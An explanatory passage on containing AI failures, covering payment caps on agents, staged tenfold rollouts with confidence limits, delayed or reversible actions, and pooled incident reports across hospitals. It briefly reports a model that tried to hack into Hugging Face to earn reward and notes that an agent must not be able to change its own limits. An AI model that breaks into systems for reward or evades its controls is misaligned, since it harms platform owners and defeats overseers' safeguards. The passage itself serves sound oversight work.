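Some limits don't depend on knowing the failure rate. Suppose an AI agent can make at most 20 payments a day, of up to $500 each, before a person reviews them. It can't lose more than $10,000 between daily reviews, whatever its defect. The reviewer still has to recognise bad payments, and the agent must be unable to change the limits. Christiano mentions a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to earn reward. A spending limit would offer little protection if it were on a computer that such a model could break into.

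Staged release limits how many failures can occur before anyone can respond. If the first 1,000 uses produce no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or about 30 failures in the next 10,000 uses. If those also produce no failure, the limit drops to about 0.03%, or about 30 failures in the next 100,000. A developer who expands use tenfold at a time can limit the expected failures at each stage, as long as people notice failures before the next expansion and the new users resemble the earlier ones. A release that starts in one hospital and then adds others doesn't meet the second condition, so the developer would have to start with a small number of uses at each new hospital.

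Delaying actions or making them reversible gives people more time to notice a failure. A bank that holds an agent's payments for a day can cancel the bad ones that customers report. If customers report 90% of bad payments within that day, only a tenth of them go through. Some actions can't be undone, such as publishing private records. An overseer can reserve those for people or require independent evidence before the model acts.

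Organisations can also find rare failures sooner by sharing reports. If a classifier makes a serious mistake on one X-ray in 100,000, a hospital that takes 5,000 a year will see it about once in 20 years and probably treat it as a fluke. Two hundred such hospitals together will see it about ten times a year. Investigators can look for a pattern in reports that include the image, the model version and the scanner settings. Even if they can't name the pattern, they can withdraw the model from the hospitals or scanners where the failures occur.
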